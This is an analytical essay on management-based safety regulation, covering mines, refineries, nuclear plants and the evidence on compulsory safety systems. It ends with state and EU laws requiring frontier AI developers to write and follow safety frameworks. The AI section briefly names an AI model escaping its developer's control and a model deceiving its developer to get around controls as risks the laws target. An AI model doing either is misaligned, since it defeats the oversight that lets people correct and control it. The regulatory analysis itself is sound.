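A fair test would separate the effect of a reform from the culture a plant already had. Suppose a regulator chose 20 of 40 plants at random and moved their safety engineers out of the plant managers' control. If Hopkins is right, after a few years staff at those 20 should behave differently even in matters the reform didn't cover, such as reporting hazards in areas that auditors don't visit. The change should also outlast the manager who introduced it. If culture can't be engineered, results should vary widely among the 20, depending on how staff interpreted the reform. Silbey's point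 about power would gain support if reports led to repairs mainly where workers had a union or could stop the job.

### One corporate system at different mines

Some Australian mines with the same safety system had very different results, although new systems were not assigned to mines at random. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied 13 mines owned by two companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They and the companies chose the mines to include both good and bad performers. They spent two days at each mine, privately interviewed a total of 151 managers and workers, and also spoke to 12 corporate managers.

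About seven years earlier, Minerals Inc had introduced company-wide safety standards, backed by audits, an electronic database and a programme in which staff observed one another's behaviour. Recorded incidents fell steadily and some mines won industry awards. But when Gunningham and Sinclair ranked five of its mines on five years of injury figures and audit scores, the worst performed twice as badly as the best. Workers at the three low-ranked mines deeply distrusted their managers, unlike those at the two high-ranked ones.

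Distrust kept the system from working. Workers did not report incidents for fear that managers would punish them, and some ignored procedures that they thought existed to protect management. Much also depended on the deputies, the lowest-ranking managers, who spent the whole shift underground with the crew and had usually been promoted from it. Several had stopped a job for safety reasons and then received a humiliating reprimand from their supervisor. After that, deputies risked less by doing the minimum. Some middle managers let overdue safety actions pile up because they saw the system as paperwork or as a way for their superiors to control them.

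Coal Company, by contrast, had long left safety to each mine and adopted common standards reluctantly, partly because new regulations required safety management systems. One corporate leader admitted that he lost interest when he read systems charts, and several mine managers had no confidence in head office. The company's eight mines varied about as widely as those of Minerals Inc.

At one mine, miners had to write a safety analysis on a card at the start of each shift and before every new job. They readily admitted it was common to take a week's worth of cards home and fill them in beforehand. Workers at a Coal Company mine said managers would be angry if they took the time to complete a card for every new task.

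The ranking at Minerals Inc has weaknesses. It included audit scores, so a mine could rank low partly because it ignored the system, and injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Poor safety can also cause distrust, since miners remembered past accidents and betrayals for generations. But workers who distrusted managers reported fewer incidents, which would have made the worst mines look better than they were.

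Even so, the results count against the idea that a company can create a culture simply by imposing the right practices. One senior manager at Minerals Inc had applied something like Hopkins's argument, saying that "you need to focus on behaviors" before attitudes. Gunningham and Sinclair found that the surveillance and discipline that came with this approach could deepen distrust.

But they also found that managers could build trust deliberately. At the best mines, managers answered complaints promptly, even when the answer was no, and gave deputies training and support. One manager had shut down his mine at great expense to deal with a hazard. At another mine, workers adopted the unpopular observation programme because a respected group of miners had helped shape it from the start.

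The best mines gave workers and local managers more autonomy, whereas Hopkins wants more central control. These approaches conflict less if they apply to different decisions. For example, head office can forbid anyone to run a machine with a broken alarm, while the crew decides how to carry out the checks.

A law can require much of what worked, including consultation, training and a right to stop dangerous work, but it can't make a mine manager keep a promise. Harsh enforcement can also do damage. After a mining disaster in New South Wales, the state's inspectors moved from persuasion to a much tougher approach based on deterrence. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) argue in *Regulation and the role of trust* that persuasion can leave inspectors too close to the industry, but the tougher approach can be just as counterproductive.

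### Laws that address culture directly

Since 2002, Norway's petroleum regulations have required companies to encourage a sound health, safety and environment culture through continuous work to reduce risk. An inspector can ask a company what it has done and order improvements. But the regulations set no test for a "sound" culture, so an inspector who finds a frightened crew will usually have a stronger case under a specific rule, such as one on maintenance or working hours.

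Norway also gives workers' elected safety delegates the right to halt dangerous work, which addresses Silbey's concern about power more directly than the culture clause does. The regulator has surveyed offshore workers about safety every two years since 2001, so it can see where their confidence is falling. But it can't easily tell what the clause has achieved, because the clause applied to the whole industry at once.

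California adopted a more specific rule in 2017, five years after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Refineries must assess their process safety culture at least every five years, with workers taking part. The assessment must cover how managers respond to reports of hazards, whether bonus schemes discourage reporting, and whether staff put safety first in an emergency. The refinery manager must sign the report, and the company must correct the problems described in it.

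An inspector can therefore cite a refinery for a late or incomplete assessment or for failing to make corrections, but not for having a poor culture. The duty is another form of management-based regulation, and a refinery could comply formally without improving its culture. Serious fires broke out at PBF Energy's Martinez refinery in February 2025 and Chevron's El Segundo refinery that October. The rule has not ended major accidents in California, but two fires are too few to show whether the assessments reduce the risk.

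The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose not to make safety culture a binding requirement. Its concern about culture had grown after workers found severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2002. Silbey recounts that leaks had eaten through more than six inches (about 17 cm) of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's 2011 policy statement describes nine traits of a good safety culture, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people can raise concerns. An inspector can't cite a plant for lacking these traits, but the NRC can act on related breaches of binding rules, which require plants to correct safety problems and forbid retaliation against workers who report them.

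In March 2016 the NRC wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about a "chilled work environment" at its Watts Bar plant, where control room operators did not feel free to raise concerns. So a regulator can detect and challenge a bad culture even when no binding rule requires a good one. But the NRC stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, and few other safety regulators could watch a workplace so closely.

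### Measuring culture and gaming the score

All these approaches need a way to find out what a culture is like. Anonymous surveys can reach the whole workforce cheaply. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* lists topics from the survey the Baker Panel used at BP's refineries, including whether managers acted promptly on concerns and whether production pressure led people to cut corners. These questions are more about practices than feelings, as Hopkins would want, but the answers are still workers' perceptions.

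Interviews can explain an answer. Gunningham and Sinclair learned about the cards because they spoke to miners privately and promised confidentiality, which an inspector who may prosecute can't always promise. Observation can show how people behave, but NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, describes the visible signs of culture as easy to measure and difficult to interpret. A control room may be quiet because operators are concentrating or because nobody dares to speak.

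Definitions of safety culture differ, so two consultants who say they are measuring it may measure different things. The OECD cites a study that found poor safety culture contributed to 12 of 15 major petrochemical accidents between 1980 and 2010, but that count covers only plants that had accidents.

Attaching legal consequences to a survey score gives managers another reason to distort it. Suppose the law requires 80% of a refinery's workers to say that they can raise concerns safely, but only 280 of its 400 workers, or 70%, would say so. If managers schedule the survey so that 60 of the other 120 miss it, the result rises to 280 out of 340, or 82%, even though every answer is true. Managers could also raise the score by leaving out contractors, although the people killed at Texas City were contractors.

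Workers may also slant their answers. If a low score could close the refinery, even frightened workers have a reason to rate it highly, while workers in a pay dispute could use a low score as leverage. California's rule reduces this temptation because it sets no pass mark. A regulator can reduce it further by using surveys only to decide where to inspect. If one crew reports fear of reprisals, inspectors can interview its members and compare their hazard reports with the maintenance records. They can then base any penalty on evidence of retaliation or neglected repairs, which managers can't change by rescheduling a survey.

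## What studies have measured

Inspectors can use surveys to decide where to look, but legislators also want to know whether these laws reduce harm. Researchers cannot observe the same plant with and without the law at the same time, so they compare firms before and after it takes effect, or firms it covers with firms it does not. The results depend on how similar the firms were to begin with.

The main review of the evidence on workplace injuries is Robson, Clarke and colleagues' *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007), from the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto. They found 23 relevant studies, of which thirteen were good enough to use and only one was of high quality. The results were mostly favourable and none was negative, but the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems. Britain's Centre for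 Reviews and Dissemination appraised the review and thought this conclusion reflected the limits of the studies.

The results are still hard to combine, despite more research. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), RAND Europe found 2,147 reviews of workplace safety measures in general, 53 of which met its criteria. The underlying studies came from many disciplines and analysed safety measures in very different ways.

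### Compulsory systems in Norway and Canada

An earlier and longer version of the Toronto review, Robson, Clarke and colleagues' *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2005), describes five studies of systems that the law required. One tracked only how many Norwegian firms had complied. The other four looked for effects:

| Place | Comparison | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
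|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, all industries | Firms further along in setting up the required system against firms that had done less | 2,092 firms, surveyed in 1993 | Absenteeism improved more in firms that were further along; no significant link with accidents | The absence and accident data end in mid-1992, six months after the rule took effect |
| Norway, garages | The same, in 1996 | 1,567 managers and workers at 237 garages | Fewer muscle and joint symptoms where managers reported a fuller system; no significant difference in sick leave | A single survey can't show whether the system or good managers made the difference |
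| Ontario | Injury claims before and after a 1979 law, from 1976 to 1989, with shops as a rough control group | 637 workplaces | About 18% fewer lost-time injuries in manufacturing; no significant change in retail | Other changes in the same years, including to workers' compensation |
| Quebec | Industries where more or fewer firms had prevention programmes, 1985–88 | 19 manufacturing sectors | Faster productivity growth where more firms had programmes | No measure of injuries, and well-run industries may do better at both |

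The Ontario study provides the best evidence of the four, because it followed injuries for ten years after the law and had a comparison group. Injuries did not fall in retail, where key parts of the law did not apply. But retail is only a rough comparison for manufacturing, which the recession of the early 1980s hit harder. Injuries tend to fall when factories lay off their newest workers, although the study adjusted for employment.

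It is also unclear what the Ontario study tested. The law made joint committees of managers and workers compulsory in firms with more than 20 employees, and Robson and colleagues consider its requirements limited compared with later standards. The 18% may therefore be due as much to giving workers a say as to hazard planning.

Norway's internal-control rule was closer to a modern safety management system. From January 1992 it required every enterprise, whatever its size, to set up such a system and document it. In 1993 only 8% of firms said they had finished, and 66% had not begun. More than half of those that had not begun had never heard of the rule. The share that said they had finished rose to 45% by 1996 but only 47% by 1999, even though the government had revised the rule in 1997 to put more weight on activities and less on documents. These figures come from telephone interviews, mostly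 with managers, who may have exaggerated.

Such slow uptake makes an effect hard to find in national figures. If a system cut injuries by 20% in firms that used it, and 45% of otherwise similar firms used it, the overall rate would fall by only 9%. A change in the mix of industries could easily hide a drop that small.

### Firms that choose a certified system

The largest recent studies concern OHSAS 18001, a private standard for safety management systems that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Firms adopted it voluntarily, and outside auditors certified them. Firms that volunteer probably care more about safety than firms that act only because the law requires it, so a legal mandate might not have the effects these studies found.

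Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. Three years after certification, the certified workplaces had a 15% lower risk of severe accidents. The gap had already been 14% two years before certification, so the later figure alone would be misleading evidence of the system's effect. The researchers note that some firms may have made their improvements while preparing for certification, in which case the standard would deserve some credit.

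American results were more favourable. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. They then matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed at each. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%. Matching can't rule out a hidden cause, such as a new manager who brings in the standard and also replaces worn machinery. The American injury figures also come from employers' own records. The two studies don't settle whether certification prevents accidents, but both give reason to distrust a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms.

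*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, by Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), reports that among 211 certified American manufacturers, safety improved more in firms whose operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. These firms, too, had chosen certification, so the result may not hold for compulsory systems. If it does, a refinery may have more to gain from them than a warehouse.

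The four older studies of voluntary systems that Robson and colleagues accepted were much smaller, and three covered a single workplace each. At a Winnipeg hospital, for example, the accident insurance rate fell 23% between 1990 and 1995, from $1.51 to $1.17 per $100 of payroll, while the rate across the province fell 7%. Without the hospital's earlier rates, nobody can tell whether its costs were already falling or had been unusually high in 1990. The reviewers also suspected that journals were more likely to publish success stories.

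### The effect of an inspection

A government could instead spend its money on more inspectors. Their effect is also hard to measure, because they often visit workplaces where an accident has just happened. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can give highly inaccurate results.

California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

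The study only approximated a randomized experiment. The researchers did not have the agency's list of candidate workplaces, so they built the comparison group themselves, and inspectors had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces they visited. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, an appraisal with the same title as the study, rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

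In a later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found almost the same figure for a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. They estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would do the most good.

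This 9% is more trustworthy than Ontario's 18% because chance played a large part in deciding which workplaces were inspected. The two figures can't be used to rank inspections against management-based laws, because an inspection affects one workplace while a law covers thousands, and inspectors can enforce a duty to plan as well as a rule about guards. None of these studies compared a management-based law with fixed rules enforced by the same number of inspectors.

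Inspectors also seem to affect whether firms keep their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to self-regulation. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

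Regulators don't choose at random which firms to watch or threaten, so part of this pattern may reflect differences between the firms. For example, a facility that commits to self-regulation only under threat may have been reluctant all along. Still, the finding about poor compliers counts against trying to reform the worst firms by making them regulate themselves. The Gujarat audit experiment is more encouraging, because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most.

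### Laws that require pollution plans

The clearest evidence in favour of management-based law concerns pollution. In the early 1990s, 14 American states had toxic chemical planning laws like the one in Massachusetts. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Plants under these laws cut toxic releases more than plants elsewhere and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference from similar plants outside the laws at nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes).

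Bennear could compare changes over time in states with and without a law, which no study of Norway's nationwide rule could do. The main weakness of this comparison is that states didn't adopt the laws at random. States where concern about toxic chemicals was strong enough to pass a law may also have more frequent inspections or more active campaigners. Total pounds are also a poor measure of harm, since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

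Plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later study of pollution-prevention programmes, finds strong evidence that the programmes can affect releases. It also notes that closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether the regulators can check them. If they can't, a plant can report lower releases without reducing them.

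Programmes without legal force have a weaker record. About 300 American metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary EPA programme in 1998 and could show large improvements since 1992. Coglianese and Nash report that many of those improvements predated the programme, and that the researcher who studied it thought its effect was limited at best. They also describe a survey of 3,200 factories. Managers of factories that had set up environmental management systems because their customers insisted reported more progress than other managers on energy, recycling and leaks, but not in other areas.

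### Safety systems in transport and dangerous plants

*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, examined whether such systems work in aviation, shipping and rail. Thomas began with 2,009 articles and kept 37. Only 14 of these concerned systems meant to prevent rare, catastrophic accidents. Two of the 14 were about aviation, two about shipping and none about rail.

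Nearly half of the 37 studies measured safety only by asking people about it. When the same manager rates both the firm's system and its safety, an optimist will rate both highly, creating a correlation that has nothing to do with accidents. Two studies with more objective data found lower accident rates in certified firms in manufacturing and chemicals, but the Danish results show why such comparisons are unreliable. The only randomised trial did not measure accidents or injuries.

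Only four studies had objective data from industries with a risk of catastrophe. In one, researchers scored European plants with a standard audit, and the scores did not predict injuries or leaks. Another used American data from several industries and found no real relationship between everyday safety and major accidents, which fits what happened at the Texas City refinery. But a British offshore study found lower accident rates where managers were committed to safety and where the company promoted its workers' health. Health checks don't prevent gas leaks, so the health promotion was probably a sign of a well-run company.

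In the summary, Thomas tells transport companies that safety management systems do appear to reduce accidents, but in the discussion Thomas concludes that even the latest research could not adequately answer whether they do. The more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better. Since then, several aviation investigations have found significant problems in how operators use their systems, and the ATSB is collecting the common faults for its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*. A list of faults may help airlines fix their systems, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the systems prevent.

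Researchers have more accidents to study under the American chemical rules. Coglianese and Nash describe an analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities by Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania. He found that economic conditions, regulation and pressure from the local community all influenced accident and injury rates. But the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a risk management programme, because he would have needed comparable records from plants outside the rule, or from before it.

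EPA's own count also lacks a comparison group, so the fall in reportable accidents that the agency cites could be due to the rule, newer equipment, lower output or less complete reporting. The fall is too large to attribute to chance if the accidents were independent of one another.

### Thirty years without a disaster

If an industry has one disaster every ten years on average and a new safety management law changes nothing, the chance of *T* years without a disaster is exp(−0.1 × *T*), assuming that disasters happen independently and at a steady rate. The chance is 37% for ten years, so ten years without a disaster doesn't prove that the law works. The chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting the old rate, after about 30 years.

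Even a law that halved the risk would probably fail this test, because the industry would still have only a 22% chance of going 30 years without a disaster. It would also have a 22% chance of a disaster in the first five years, which newspapers would report as a failure of the law.

The old rate is uncertain as well. If the estimate of one disaster in ten years comes from a single disaster in one decade, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one every 400 years to one every two years. Over three decades a railway or refinery will also replace much of its equipment, so the estimate of the law's effect would include the effect of the new equipment. Researchers could accumulate years of data faster by pooling several countries, but they would have to show that the countries' industries and laws were similar.

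### Leaks, near misses and overdue repairs

Regulators therefore look for events that have the same causes as disasters but happen more often. Leaks are an obvious choice at chemical plants, where most fires and explosions begin with one. If an industry had 200 serious leaks in the year before a law and 160 in the year after, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20, so a researcher would have an answer in two years instead of 30.

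Leak counts would show a law's effect on leaks, which may differ from its effect on major accidents. A law might stop many small leaks from worn seals and leave in place a badly designed relief valve that could one day destroy the plant. Counting leaks by size and by the safeguard that failed helps, because a leak that gets past two barriers is a better warning than a dripping flange.

Near misses, such as when staff stop a tank from overflowing at the last moment, come even closer to the causes of a disaster. But they are counted only if someone reports them, and a good law may change how often people do. Suppose a plant has 100 leaks and near misses a year and staff report 40% of them. A new law then protects workers who speak up and makes reporting compulsory. The actual number of events falls 20%, to 80, but staff now report 70% of them. The official count therefore rises 40%, from 40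 to 56, even though the plant has become safer.

Reported figures can also understate the number of incidents. If managers lose their bonuses when leaks increase, they may call a leak a "minor release" and leave it out. A narrower legal definition of a reportable event also lowers the count, without anyone being dishonest. Rates can mislead too, since Canada's railway accident rate could have fallen simply because trains carried more freight.

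Researchers can reduce these errors by finding a second count that staff don't control. Gas detectors keep electronic logs, and pressure records show when a relief valve opened. If the logs show 50 releases and the reports include 20, the reporting rate is about 40%, and a researcher can check whether it changed when the law did. Random visits by an independent team would provide a similar check on tests and repairs.

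Overdue corrective actions are a more direct measure of the system itself. A plant that has known about a corroded pipe for a year without replacing it has a failing system, whether or not the pipe ever bursts. Managers can improve this figure too, by extending deadlines or closing jobs early. A fairer measure is the number of days between someone finding a serious fault and an inspector confirming the repair. This measure works only for hazards the plant has already found.

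### What the evidence supports

For everyday injuries, the evidence leans in favour of compulsory systems, but it doesn't reliably show how much they help. The best estimate of a law's effect is Ontario's fall of 18%, which comes from a single province more than thirty years ago. Britain's long fall in workplace deaths is also inconclusive, since other European countries improved almost as fast. The studies of inspections are stronger, and they suggest that a government should not cut inspections to fund a new management duty.

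The case for planning laws is stronger for pollution than for explosions. Bennear's study covers many plants in several states, and its result is plausible because factories often save money by using fewer chemicals. That reason applies poorly to explosions. A second alarm on a tank saves the owner nothing in most years, so a firm that identifies the need for one may still decide not to buy it.

No study has shown whether a compulsory SMS reduces major accidents. Regulators have to rely on accident investigations, engineering arguments and tests of whether particular safeguards work. They could get better evidence by changing how they introduce new requirements. For example, a regulator planning to begin effectiveness audits at 200 plants over four years could draw lots for the order, then compare verified leaks and overdue repairs at audited plants with those at plants still waiting.

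## Laws that make AI developers write and follow safety frameworks

AI developers began writing frontier safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Typically, a developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for it. If a model reaches that level of capability, the developer promises stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model.

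At first these were only promises. Since 2025, three American states and the European Union have given them legal force in different ways.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

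Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

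The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, internal governance and the risks of the company's own use of its models. The legislature chose the topics but left the content to the company, which sets its own thresholds and decides how much outside assessment is enough.

If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Punishing companies for breaking their own rules is the central idea of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, although the penalty here is civil rather than criminal. A company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

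Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, a developer must report the theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if the theft leads to death or injury. The definition of a reportable incident leaves out many near misses but includes one kind of warning sign. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

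Employees who assess or manage these risks have special protection when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If employees trust the channel enough to use it, the quarterly reports could give directors the kind of warning that never reached Buncefield's budget holders.

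### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantially rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The rewrite brought it close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it adopted the same $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

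The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten topics, whereas California's law requires them only to describe their approach. They have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense and can make further rules, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks. A large developer cannot operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but this is closer to registering a business than to obtaining a licence, because the statement mainly covers the developer's ownership, addresses and contacts.

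Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law starts to take effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to have a framework or hire an auditor until a year later. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires a yearly outside audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

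Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an outside auditor with access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a redacted copy to the state.

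Illinois's audit rules are stricter than OSHA's, which let a chemical plant audit itself, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois requires none of the changes that made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment, such as random assignment and payment from a central fund. Even if an auditor's fee does not depend on its findings, the auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year.

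The Illinois audit is also mainly a compliance audit. Suppose a developer's framework promises to block questions about making weapons with a filter and to test the filter every quarter. The auditor must check that the developer runs the filter and the tests, but does not have to check whether a determined user could get around the filter, which an effectiveness audit would examine.

### The European Union's code of practice

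The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The Act says little about how to do this, so independent experts led the drafting of a code of practice, whose safety and security chapter describes one way to comply. The European Commission considers this chapter relevant only to the few providers of such models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these providers can choose other ways to comply, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these providers since 2 August 2026.

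The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's text, sets stricter requirements for a framework's contents than the state laws do. A company that signs must define measurable levels of risk, explain why its chosen limits are acceptable and leave a safety margin. It may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it internally. It must also give the office a detailed report on each model, usually by the time the model goes on the market. The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt.

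The code also covers how authority is divided inside the company. In one accepted arrangement, a board committee oversees the risks, and an executive who is not responsible for research or products monitors them. Another person or committee, supported by internal auditors, assures the board that the system is adequate. BP's safety experts lacked this kind of independence before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

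Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of letting staff challenge decisions internally. The code's other suggested signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and incentives that do not reward excessive risk-taking. This gives an inspector more to look for than Norway's requirement of a "sound" safety culture in its oil industry. But the signs are only examples, and the code sets no pass mark for the surveys. Managers therefore have less reason to manipulate the results, but it is also hard to prove that a company has failed to meet the measure.

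### Comparison with Braithwaite's model

| Element of the model | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027–28 | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The developer, on ten topics | The developer, on the same topics and in detail | The developer, on the same topics | The developer, to standards in the code |
| Does anyone approve them first? | No | No | No | No, but the AI Office receives them |
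| Can the state punish a breach of the developer's own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it also breaches the Act |
| Is there an independent internal unit? | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the auditor assesses internal controls | Separate risk and assurance roles are one accepted arrangement |
| Must someone tell the state if managers overrule it? | No | No | No | No |
| Who audits compliance with the framework? | No outside audit required | No outside audit required | An outside auditor, every year from 2028 | The developer assesses itself at least yearly |
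| Does the law protect staff who report? | Yes, mainly safety staff | No special protection in the Act | Yes, mainly safety staff | Yes, under EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the four regimes requires the state to approve the framework before the developer acts on it, or requires a safety director to tell the regulator when managers overrule the safety staff. The AI Office can ask for records of key decisions, but it would have to know when to ask. California and Illinois let an employee report an overruling that creates a serious danger, whereas Braithwaite wanted to make reporting compulsory. The employee bears the risk of deciding to speak, which a director with a legal duty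 to report would not bear.

The penalties also differ greatly in size. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. The gap would narrow if a state court counted many violations separately, and a lawsuit could damage a company's reputation. Even so, a company deciding whether to delay a valuable product would have little financial reason to fear a single state penalty.

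### Outside verifiers and the White House accord

Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed the shortage of trustworthy outsiders to check AI developers. Under SB 813, the state would have authorised private bodies to certify developers. In an early version, certification gave a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. A register can help to exclude bad auditors, but it does not require developers to hire good ones.

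On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These would fill some of the gaps in state laws, especially those of California and New York. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would break the law only if it had also written the accord's promise of an external auditor into a framework that a state can enforce.

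### Changing the framework

A company that cannot comply with one of its own rules can change the rule. Braithwaite's model would require the state to approve the change. In the three American states, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the state attorney general has no express power to reject those reasons.

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company said it would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

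Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. A pause at one company does not remove the danger from the others, and it may leave less careful developers in the lead. But every developer in a close race could make the same argument, and then none would pause. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Time he worried that danger could rise gradually without any single moment that caused alarm. A fixed threshold for pausing was meant to provide such a moment.

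California may never have been able to enforce the old pledge, because in December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore put its more ambitious promises in one document and its legally binding ones in another. This may encourage companies to keep making ambitious promises, but readers have to check which document a promise is in to know whether it is binding.

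The EU code leaves less room for this kind of change. A signatory must keep its framework at least up to the state of the art and record how and why it has changed. It also promises not to proceed when risks are unacceptable, with no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic has signed the code, so it remains committed to that promise in Europe. The company still makes the first decision about which risks are acceptable, but the AI Office can question its reasons.

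Penalties for breaking a framework can also encourage vague wording. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing before every release, and another promises "appropriate" outside testing. If both test for two weeks, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A regulator that approved frameworks in advance could return the second framework for revision. New York's requirement for detail may discourage such wording, but its new office has not yet shown how much detail it will expect.

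### The first complaint and the gradings

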